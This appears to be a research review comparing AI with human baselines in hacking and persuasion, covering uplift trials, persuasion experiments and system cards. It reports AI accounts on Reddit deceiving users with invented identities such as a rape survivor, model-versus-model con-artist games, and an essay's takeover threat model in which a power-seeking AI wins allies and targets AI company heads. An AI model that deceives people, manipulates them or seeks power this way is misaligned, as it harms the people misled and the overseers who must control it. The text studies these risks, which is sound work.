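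On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. But most uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening steps, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting an attack than with finishing it. The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with access, so the trial may understate what an attacker could do with a model that never refuses.

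The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a system that can run commands by itself. Working from plain instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, it solved each challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours allowed for human participants, and for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is probably close to true, but researchers rather than novices ran the test, and they stepped in when a process got stuck. A second randomized trial would show how many novices can manage it on their own.

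"Without AI" also needs a definition. If a developer is deciding whether to release a new model, the relevant attacker already has every publicly available model. The new model's uplift may then be small, even if AI as a whole helps that attacker enormously.

An expert baseline shows whether a model performs as well as experts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it as typically the most useful baseline for chemical and biological tests, because evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. A model that matches experts might replace an adviser whom an attacker lacks, but only a trial with novices can measure how much of the advice a novice could follow.

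### Defenses built against people

Security teams plan for particular attackers. A hospital may prepare for criminal gangs, while a defense ministry prepares for foreign intelligence services. An AI that hacks better than the best gangs would undermine the hospital's plans but might not undermine the ministry's. The relevant human baseline is therefore the strongest attacker the defense was meant to stop, which may be much weaker than the strongest in the world.

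The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that companies write scenarios that name the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques and the likely damage. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that companies should update these scenarios as AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This threshold doesn't name a human group. Testing a model against defenses is more direct than comparing it with people, but whether a system counts as "well-defended" still depends on which attackers it is meant to stop.

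Defenders rely on human attackers' limited patience as well as their limited skill. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* relays a warning from researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that many protections only make an attack slow and tedious, and that these fail against a machine that doesn't get bored. Barriers that block an attack outright still hold, they say.

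Suppose that finding a way into a network takes 1,000 hours of dull searching, and that the data inside is worth $30,000 to a thief. At $60 an hour, the search costs $60,000, so a human thief would lose money. At ARTEMIS's lower rate, it costs about $18,000, and 100 copies could finish it in ten hours. Whether this kind of defense holds depends more on the attacker's budget and patience than on their skill, so it fails even against an AI no more skilled than the people it was built to stop.

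Few experiments test defenses properly. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the network's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attacks alone doesn't measure.

### Changing public opinion

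The effect of AI on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches and what would have influenced them otherwise. As a rough model, suppose that a share $r$ of the population has a conversation with a persuasive AI. Let $a$ be the average effect of that conversation, and let $d$ be the effect of whatever persuasion it displaces. Average opinion then changes by

$$r(a-d)$$

If the AI reaches 5% of people and shifts them by 10 points, average opinion moves by 0.5 points when the conversation displaces nothing. It moves by 0.35 points if the AI displaces an advertisement that would have shifted them by 3 points, and by 0.15 if it displaces a canvasser who would have shifted them by 7. For an election, $a$ and $d$ should be the effects that remain on polling day, which can be much smaller than those measured right after a conversation.

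*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a persuasive video and with campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, the chatbot shifted attitudes to immigration policy by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. A three-minute video of a teacher making the case shifted them by 0.349, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

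Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. An AI can therefore be worth using even if it persuades no better than those methods. The obstacle was reach, because campaigns can buy more advertising far more easily than they can get voters to talk to a chatbot. The chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the estimate of their persuasiveness is dated, but the problem of reach remains. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes with paid participants, would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

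Chen and colleagues' experiments compare AI with video, which is the right comparison for a campaign choosing how to spend its money. They cannot show whether AI persuades better than people do, because a video is not a skilled human in conversation. Many other chatbot studies have no human comparison, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, they cannot show whether AI is a greater risk to democracy than human persuaders already are.

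In an online forum, AI persuasion mostly displaces comments from ordinary users, so typical people are the right baseline. An AI that is more persuasive than they are could change the discussion even if it would lose to every champion debater. Whether readers end up better or worse informed also depends on how accurate the displaced comments were.

### What a win or a loss implies

Researchers often can't test the group they care about, so they have to infer its performance from another group's. If an AI beats crowdworkers, the best humans may still be much better than the AI, or slightly worse. A loss is more informative, because an AI that loses to crowdworkers would also lose to anyone better than them at the same task. It therefore makes sense to start with a cheap baseline and hire experts only if the AI wins.

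Beating one group implies beating another only if the first group is better at the task, and credentials don't establish that. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, while laypeople selected through a tournament shifted them by 7.2, so a win over the canvassers alone would not have shown that AI could beat the selected laypeople.

The inference also requires the same task, conditions and scoring for everyone. Beating canvassers by text does not show that an AI would beat them on the doorstep, or that it would beat the people they outperform there. The inference can also fail in direct contests, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as happens in sports when styles clash. Scoring everyone on a common scale, such as the shift in a listener's opinion, avoids this problem.

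An AI that loses to human champions may still be dangerous, because attackers can choose poorly defended targets. Someone with very modest skills may be able to break into a company whose systems have known, unpatched flaws. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices with AI can exploit many such systems now, or will be able to very soon. Conversely, an AI that beats every champion debater may have little influence if nobody wants to talk to it.

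### The case against using champions

Champions are rare and expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues made a determined effort to recruit elite debaters and got only 56, including four world champions. Most campaigns will never employ an elite debater, and most companies will never face an elite hacking team. But developers can run as many copies of an AI as they have computers for, so many copies of an AI that performs like an ordinary professional may matter more in practice than one new champion.

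A human champion who shifts each listener by 12 points and holds four conversations an hour for eight hours would produce 384 points of opinion change in a day. A thousand copies of an AI that shifts each listener by only 7 points would produce 224,000 points at the same pace, if they could find 32,000 willing listeners. Lin and colleagues similarly write that earlier comparisons with humans in hacking missed the most important added risk, the speed and efficiency of AI systems that can run in large numbers. In their own study, one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS could start a separate process for each promising lead.

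This is a good argument for a professional baseline wherever many adequate attempts can replace one excellent attempt, but sometimes they can't. If only a handful of people in the world could find a certain flaw, a thousand copies of a less skilled AI may all miss it, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Someone who needs to persuade one judge or president cannot make up for a weak argument by talking to more people. Comparing AI with professionals doesn't show whether it can find such a flaw or persuade such a person.

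*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would not need to be vastly more persuasive than any human. Lenin and Bonaparte took control of states with human abilities, so an AI of similar skill could do the same by working through human allies. A friend of the author objected that society adapts to new kinds of manipulation, while software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. Another objection is that successful dictators were lucky. The author replies that Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and that an AI could also wait, back many allies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It could seek out the most susceptible people, or the few with the most power to offer, such as the heads of AI companies.

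The author is right that the danger depends on what an AI can achieve rather than on its rank among humans, and that persuaders who can choose their targets need less skill. But the most successful power-seekers in history were themselves an elite group, so their example doesn't support a typical-human baseline. It also doesn't show whether any AI has reached their level. Shifting opinion on a policy question by a few points is weak evidence that an AI could build a movement. One commenter observed that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers through drugs and power games as well as words. Another thought that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power and power would end up more evenly spread.

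At the other extreme, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing AI on ten broad mental abilities, including reasoning, memory and social understanding, and reporting what percentage of a human sample it outperforms on each. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. It is meant to capture both the wide range of human ability and the knowledge that people usually gain through schooling and adult life.

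Under the proposal, "better than 80% of people" has a clear meaning when readers know who the people are, and a profile of ten scores exposes weaknesses that an average would hide. This makes it a good way to find out whether AI can do what most educated adults can do. It is less suited to finding out whether AI exceeds the best humans, because in a country with 50 million educated adults, half a million are above the 99th percentile. The researchers accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, and that a result at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny. They also consider comparing AI with the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

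A representative sample of adults would be even less useful as a baseline for hacking, because most adults have never tried it. An AI that solved one beginner's puzzle might outscore nearly everyone in the sample and still be no threat to a well-run network.

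## AI persuasion measured against crowdworkers and paid laypeople

Most early claims of superhuman persuasion were based on comparing AI with members of the public whom researchers hired online for a single session. The first comparisons used written messages. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes trials in which messages by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, shifted readers' opinions about as much as messages by people. The paper's own experiment used live conversation, where a persuader has to answer objections.

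### GPT-4 against online debaters

For the final version of that experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 American adults through Prolific (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). They paid each one $3.15 for about 16 minutes, with no bonus for persuading anyone. Each person took part in one ten-minute text debate on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In 300 debates the opponent was another participant, and in the other 300 it was GPT-4, a 2023 model. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people argued for something they didn't believe. In half the debates of each kind, they also gave the opponent six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

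Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers compared the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterward. A GPT-4 opponent with the six facts raised these odds by 81.2% relative to an ordinary human opponent (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the facts raised them by 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%), so it may have been no better than the crowdworkers. Having the facts did not measurably help human opponents.

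The study's headline figure, 64.4%, is another way of writing the 81.2%. If the odds in the AI's favor are 1.812 to 1, its share is

$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812}\approx 0.644$$

The 64.4% figure comes from comparing pairs of people, one who debated the personalized GPT-4 and one who debated a human. In 64.4% of the pairs where one person ended up closer to their opponent's view than the other did, that person had debated GPT-4. The figure leaves out ties, which are likely on a five-point scale. If 30% of pairs tied, GPT-4 would come out ahead in 45% of all pairs and the human in 25%. So 64.4% is not the share of people whom GPT-4 persuaded, and no human and AI competed for the same listener.

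The human baseline was also low in absolute terms. After every kind of debate except those with the personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move away from their opponent and toward the side they had just defended. The design partly explains this, because the listener was arguing too, and people who argue for a position often become more attached to it. GPT-4 faced the same obstacle, but "more persuasive than humans" here means more persuasive than crowdworkers who on average failed to persuade their opponents.

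Assigning sides at random might have handicapped the humans, since they sometimes had to argue against their own convictions and GPT-4 has none. When Salvi and colleagues kept only the debates in which the human opponent argued for a view they already held, the personalized GPT-4 still did better. People might also concede more easily to a machine. Participants recognized GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with it more. Adjusting for this belief reduced the advantage only from 81% to 70%. The researchers could not rule out an effect of time pressure, since the humans had three or four minutes for each stage of the debate.

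*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected an error in the analysis. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal facts than without them (P = 0.04), but the correct value is P = 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The experiment still shows that a personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than crowdworkers, but it doesn't establish that personalization was the reason. This matters because many people took the study as evidence about microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals.

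### Paying laypeople for results

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders extra for success. The paper first came out in 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Philipp Schoenegger as first author. The team revised and retitled it in 2026.

Both versions report the same main experiment, with 1,242 people from Prolific who earned £5 for about half an hour. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions were trivia, some offered a made-up alternative to the right answer, and some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The experiment randomly assigned persuaders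 to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Persuaders earned rewards when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers could win prizes for accuracy.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Since about half of the instructions favored each answer, a persuader who typed nothing would have scored about 50%, so humans added about 10 points and Claude about 17.5. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got 62.4% right with a human persuader and 55.1% with Claude, compared with 70.2% for people working alone.

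The 2025 version concluded that language models already exceed humans in this setting, although it had tested only one. The 2026 version added a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and drew more qualified conclusions. The two experiments shared the trivia and made-up-answer questions, which allow a rough comparison:

| Persuader | Chose the persuader's answer, overall | When it was right | When it was wrong |
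|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with bonuses | 59.3% | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 62.6% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 94.0% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek's lead over humans was less than half of Claude's. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so this comparison uses the first experiment's persuaders, who advised different quiz takers at a different time. Even so, the results are a good reason not to generalize from one model's advantage over humans to AI as a whole.

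The revised paper also says that the AI's advantage depends on whether it is telling the truth. Across all questions, Claude led humans by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. Without the 12 easiest questions, the first gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant in the same test. However, the lead for right answers may be smaller because quiz takers chose the right answer so often with a human persuader that Claude had little room to do better. On an odds scale, which allows for this, the two advantages are similar. With the easy questions removed, the odds that a quiz taker followed Claude were 1.54 times the odds of following a human for right answers and 1.64 times for wrong ones.

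The third qualification is that the advantage fades. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question and lost about a point with each question after that, so it was about 4 points ahead on the tenth. Human persuaders were about as successful at the end as at the start. The 2025 version already reported this decline, but the 2026 version gives it more weight and links it to quiz takers learning that the AI was unreliable. Advisers don't usually lie half the time, so an honest AI might keep more of its lead. But a real campaign or scam could involve far more than ten exchanges, and we can learn little from single-session studies about how people would respond by then.

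### What bonuses fix and what they leave

Researchers pay human persuaders bonuses to rule out the possibility that an AI won because the humans weren't trying. Liu and colleagues make a fair case that this objection applies less to their result than to earlier work. But they did not randomly assign some persuaders to a flat fee and others to a bonus, so their experiment can't show how much the bonuses improved human persuasion. Comparing their persuaders with those of Salvi and colleagues doesn't help, because one group debated political questions and the other discussed quiz answers.

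The chat logs suggest that effort was only part of the problem. Claude sent 9,027 messages averaging 29 words, and the humans sent 3,538 averaging 13. Across 354 ten-question quizzes, that is about one 13-word message per question from a human and 75 words from Claude. Some of the humans may have been lazy despite the bonus, but each chat was short, and a larger bonus could not have made them type more than five times as fast.

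A bonus doesn't give people knowledge they lack, either. The rules banned web searches and AI tools, so the human persuaders had to rely on memory. When a quiz taker asked one of them about the alternative to Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, the persuader had never heard of it. Claude, asked the same question, described the painting and gave its auction price. An AI would have this kind of advantage outside the laboratory too, but a professional persuader would normally prepare the facts beforehand.

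Skill is harder to separate from effort. Humans used hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the AI models did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded people partly by sounding more certain. Coaching could probably teach people to hedge less, but the persuaders received none, and they did not measurably improve over ten questions with one partner. Salvi and colleagues allowed each participant only one debate so that practice would not make some people more skilled than others, but this also meant that every human in the study was a beginner at the task.

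Claude wrote more than the humans in the quiz, but an AI can beat crowdworkers while writing less. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more than it did. GPT-4's arguments relied more on logic and facts, while the humans told more stories and expressed more support and trust.

The listener's incentives also matter, since someone with nothing at stake may go along with anyone. Among the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, the 50 most accurate each won £10. The bonus averaged 71 pence per person on top of the £5 fee, a weak reason to care about the answer. People deciding how to vote or where to put their savings may resist more, or at least take longer to decide.

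For a stronger lay baseline, researchers would need to select good persuaders and let them practice, as well as pay them for results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with laypeople they selected through a tournament.

### Percentiles from Reddit

The forum r/ChangeMyView offers a different lay baseline because its users argue for their own reasons, not because a researcher pays them. It also has far more users than any experiment could recruit, which makes it tempting to report an AI's performance as a percentile.

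OpenAI did this when testing its models for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model o1, the company collected posts from the forum and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models answer the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these grades and defined the model's percentile as

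$$P(\text{a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply})$$

OpenAI's o1 model scored about 80% to 90%, as did the earlier GPT-4o. The company said that "clear superhuman performance" would require more than 95%.

That 95% mark refers to the chance of beating one human reply drawn at random, so passing it doesn't show that a model matches the top persuaders. A model that beats 96% of human replies and always loses to the other 4% would pass. If 4% of the forum's 4 million members wrote those better replies, about 160,000 people would be more persuasive than a model that OpenAI would call clearly superhuman.

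The mark can also be too strict. Suppose that all humans are equally skilled, that the quality of their replies follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the AI's replies vary just as much around an average 2 points higher. The AI is then more persuasive than every human on average. But because both sides have good and bad days, it beats a random human reply only

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\right)\approx 92\%$$

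of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It would miss the 95% mark while outperforming everyone on the forum. A test of whether AI beats the best persuaders needs many replies from each person, so that it can identify the best people rather than the best replies.

OpenAI's choice of human replies makes the score even harder to interpret. A random reply from a persuasive set is harder to beat than a random comment from the forum, and the system card doesn't specify how OpenAI chose the set. The evaluators, who weren't the people the replies were meant to persuade, judged how persuasive a reply looked. This may differ from how much it would sway someone who disagrees.

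OpenAI summarized these results by calling o1's persuasion human-level, similar to human writing but not better than top human writers. The test doesn't support either claim very well. A model that beats a random reply from a set of persuasive replies 80% to 90% of the time is considerably better than most of that set, and the test had no measure of top writers. The claim about top writers may have been correct in 2024, but showing that would have required a different experiment.

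OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, reported the same range on the forum test for a newer model. In February, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* dropped that test and kept two games in which one AI manipulates another. In the first, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, and in the second it tries to make GPT-4o say a secret word. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of the con-artist games and won 72% of the secret-word games. These games let OpenAI compare its models cheaply, but they have neither a human persuader nor a human target, so they can't show whether any model is superhuman.

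OpenAI said it was rethinking its approach because real-world persuasion depends on more than good writing, such as personalization and repeated contact. Then, in April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the company's main system for tracking severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle the problem through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. OpenAI was right that a persuasiveness score leaves out much of the danger, but the change also removed an obligation to measure the part a score can capture.

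### The Zurich field experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic and much more controversial experiment on the same forum. For several months from late 2024, their AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments in reply to real users, without those users' knowledge or consent. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university criticized it and the researchers decided not to publish their paper.

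The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) compared how often AI and human comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView won a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view. One version of the AI tailored its comments to personal traits that another model had guessed from the user's posting history, and 18% of its comments won deltas. The rate was 17% for a version without this information, 9% for a version trained on the forum's past successful comments, and about 3% for humans. Ranked against individual users by success rate, the tailored version was at the 99th percentile of all users and the 98th percentile of those the researchers classed as experts.

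Unlike OpenAI's percentiles, these rank people, and the judges were the users whose own views were being challenged. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary online argument than the debates or the quiz. The first two versions performed almost equally, so this experiment, like the corrected result from Salvi and colleagues, gives only weak evidence that personal information helped.

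A high percentile on this forum is less impressive than it sounds, though, because users' success rates reflect chance as well as skill. At a success rate of 3%, someone who posts ten comments has a 74% chance of winning no deltas ($0.97^{10}\approx 0.74$). Many users of average skill will therefore have a rate of zero, and an AI can pass them with very little success. Luck also lifts some users to the top of the ranking, since someone who comments twice and wins one delta has a rate of 50%.

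The AI also had advantages unrelated to skill at argument. It was always trying to change the poster's mind, whereas many users comment to make a joke or add a detail. It could also claim whatever experience suited the argument, and most people would not falsely claim to be a rape survivor to persuade someone. A human willing to lie in the same way might also have done better than the average commenter. The researchers withdrew the paper, so it never went through peer review, which might have tested these explanations.

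### How far a win over laypeople goes

The debate and quiz studies are evidence that particular models meet Cunningham's weak definition of superhuman persuasion on particular tasks. The personalized GPT-4 beat the average unprepared crowdworker in a short debate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the average layperson working for a bonus in a short quiz. Neither study can show that a model meets the strong definition, even among its own participants. Each crowdworker debated only one person and each human persuader advised only one quiz taker, so the researchers couldn't identify the best human persuader. Some quiz takers followed their human persuader on every question, but they may have been easily persuaded rather than paired with someone highly skilled.

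GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so newer models that are willing to do the task would probably also win where these models won. Their failures to win, such as GPT-4's failure to clearly beat crowdworkers in early 2024 without personal information, are much weaker evidence of what a current model would do. DeepSeek v3's narrow lead is out of date for the same reason.

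The Zurich figures suggest that AI was already much more persuasive than ordinary forum users by early 2025. But outperforming laypeople is no evidence against the hypothesis that AI trained to imitate humans can't surpass the best human persuaders.

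## AI persuasion measured against canvassers, consultants and champion debaters

Researchers can test AI against people with years of practice persuading strangers, either for a living or in competition. The results were mixed for older AI systems. Expert debaters outscored IBM's system, political consultants matched GPT-4 on positions close to their own politics, and experienced debaters split their contests with Meta's Llama 3.1 almost evenly. Hackenburg and colleagues then tested newer models against better-prepared experts, and the AI clearly won.

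### Three tests of older systems

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a human champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added arguments that people had written in advance on common themes, and arranged the results into speeches. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a former world championship grand finalist, on whether to subsidize preschool. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. This is a poor measure of skill when opinion starts out lopsided. Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with IBM's side and 13% with Natarajan's, so the system could win over at most 21% and Natarajan 87%.

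In a broader test, online raters read opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing their source, and scored Project Debater above every other automatic system tested but significantly below expert human debaters. In a separate analysis of 36 topics, the system's best-rated debates averaged 1,496 words and its worst-rated 793, mainly because it had found too little relevant material for the short ones. Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate was a territory "where humans still prevail".

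Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared messages written by GPT-4 and eight American political consultants in late 2023. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages were about the same length. The 4,955 participants, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, each read one message per issue, apart from a control group that read none. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against it.

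All eight consultants were Democrats. GPT-4 led by 3.4 to 6.3 points on the three right-leaning positions, such as support for deportations, but there was no significant difference on the three left-leaning ones. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have put less effort into them, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. The left-leaning half is the fairer comparison, though it included only nine human messages. Consultants also tend to work in teams and may spend weeks on a message, so a short text written for a survey probably understates what they can do.

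Live debate is closer to what competitive debaters train for. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the time, too close to half to show which side was better. It ranked sixth of 21 on average performance score, but each human debated only about five times, so the humans' exact order means little. Raters generally scored Llama higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

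### Recruiting stronger opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They worked much harder than earlier researchers to find good human persuaders and motivate them.

The team found the best laypeople through a four-round tournament. Over three weeks, the entrants held 9,475 conversations, and those estimated to be most persuasive advanced from each round. The team invited roughly the top tenth to face AI. The 56 elite debaters had an average of 8.9 years of competitive experience and included 11 continental champions and the four world champions. The debaters voted on which ten UK policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue the same ten. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

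The selected laypeople and the debaters earned a bonus of £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so a debater who matched AI would have made £15 each time. Debaters averaged about £8.50, or 57% of that. The canvassers had no such bonus, only their much higher hourly pay and a chance at the top prizes.

The AI side consisted of six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o. The researchers told the models to persuade mainly by giving information, which they had earlier found to be the most effective strategy. Because the AI results average over several models, they understate the lead of the best one.

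A custom website matched each listener to a human or an AI persuader as they arrived, without saying which. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns, with a median of six. Listeners answered three questions about the policy before and after, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. They then estimated each group's effect with a model of the form

$$\text{after}=\beta\,\text{before}+\text{issue}+\text{group}+\gamma\,\text{attempt}+u_{\text{persuader}}+v_{\text{listener}}+\varepsilon$$

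The group term is the persuasive effect relative to the non-political control chat. "Attempt" counts the listener's earlier conversations, since many people took part more than once. The terms $u$ and $v$ account for some persuaders being better than others and some listeners being easier to persuade, so 20 conversations with one gifted debater don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

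### Average effects

| Human group | Effect against control, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

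The first four leads compare each group with AI's average of about 12.9 points across three experiments. The last lead compares coached debaters with the AI models in their own experiment, which scored about a point above that average. Measured the same way, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

AI led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 listener subgroups examined, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded AI's average. The lead was more than twice as large among listeners who were initially fairly opposed to the position as among those who already leaned toward it. This may be partly because someone who begins at 80 out of 100 has little room to move further toward the position.

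The size of AI's lead depends heavily on which people it is compared with. AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople and about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. An experiment with only laypeople would have suggested a much larger lead than AI has over good persuaders.

The canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, and the intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely. The tournament selected laypeople for their ability to persuade Prolific users by text and gave them practice at it. A canvassing career also selects for other skills, such as getting people to stop and listen, which were of no use here. The result suggests that a researcher who wants strong opponents may do better to hold a tournament than to rely on job titles, though it doesn't show that canvassers are mediocre at canvassing.

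The debaters were only 1.1 points ahead of the selected laypeople, and the intervals overlapped. The debaters also had more notice, paid research time and a say in choosing the issues, so preparation, rather than championship-level talent, may explain some of the difference.

### Donations

People can change their answers on an attitude survey without giving up any money, but canvassers mostly ask for money, so the fourth experiment gave them a task closer to their work. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to stress what a donation achieves in practice.

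Compared with a control group, canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, but the larger effect was on the amount donors gave, which averaged about 13 pence more. By these estimates Claude was about three times as effective, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

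This is the strongest evidence that AI can change more than how people answer survey questions. But the stakes were tiny, and the money was a bonus that listeners had just received. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, and persuading someone to give that much may take trust or persistence that a ten-minute chat about a small bonus doesn't test. The canvassers were also working by text, although they usually represent the charity in person.

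Listeners rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about the conversation, including how much they learned about the charity's impact and whether they had made a concrete plan to give. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may rate their partner higher on everything, so these ratings don't show which tactic worked.

### How much lasted

In September 2026 the team asked the listeners from all four experiments to answer again. Among the 2,782 who did so from the three attitude experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, most of the effect had gone:

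| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans, all groups together | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI remained 1.5 points ahead, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4. The human figure combines champion debaters with random laypeople, so we can't tell from it whether a debater's influence lasts longer than a layperson's. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

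Because a small difference lasted for months, the original result is less likely to reflect listeners merely telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But for judging the effect on elections, 1.5 points is a better guide than the gap on the day. If AI replaced human persuaders in conversations with 5% of an electorate, average opinion several months later would differ by less than 0.1 points. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but this follow-up did not test that.

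### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters study the AI. Forty-three of the 56 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

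After the coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI, using 19% more words per message and making 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. It lasted only one round, and a debater who trained this way for a year might gain more.

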